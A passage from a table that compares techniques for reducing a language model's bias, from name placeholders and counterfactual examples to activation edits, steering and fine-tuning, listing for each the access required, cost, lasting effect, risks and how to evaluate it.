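| Placeholder with similar names | Text only | A longer prompt; one extra query per new entity | One call | Loses useful facts; other clues may reveal the entity | Swap test, accuracy, and attempts to identify the entity |
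| Counterfactual examples | Text only | Up to thousands of extra words | One call | May make the model accept false documents | Test on true and false passages |
| Activation edit | Full weights | A small calculation in every layer | While switched on | Some loss of general ability; can change overall strictness | Swap test, overall decision rates, general ability, other biases |
| Steering with two small models | Scores for every possible next word | About 30% more computation in one set-up; far less with word tables | While switched on | Unreliable when the models' formats differ | Compare answers with and without steering |
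| Fine-tuning through a vendor | Vendor's training service | No longer prompt needed | Until the vendor withdraws the model | May learn shortcuts, such as repeating the premise | Outputs only, including unrelated tasks |
| Training with full weights | Full weights | Usually none | Permanent for that copy | Can overshoot, reduce general ability or worsen other biases | Outputs and internal signals, including unrelated tasks |
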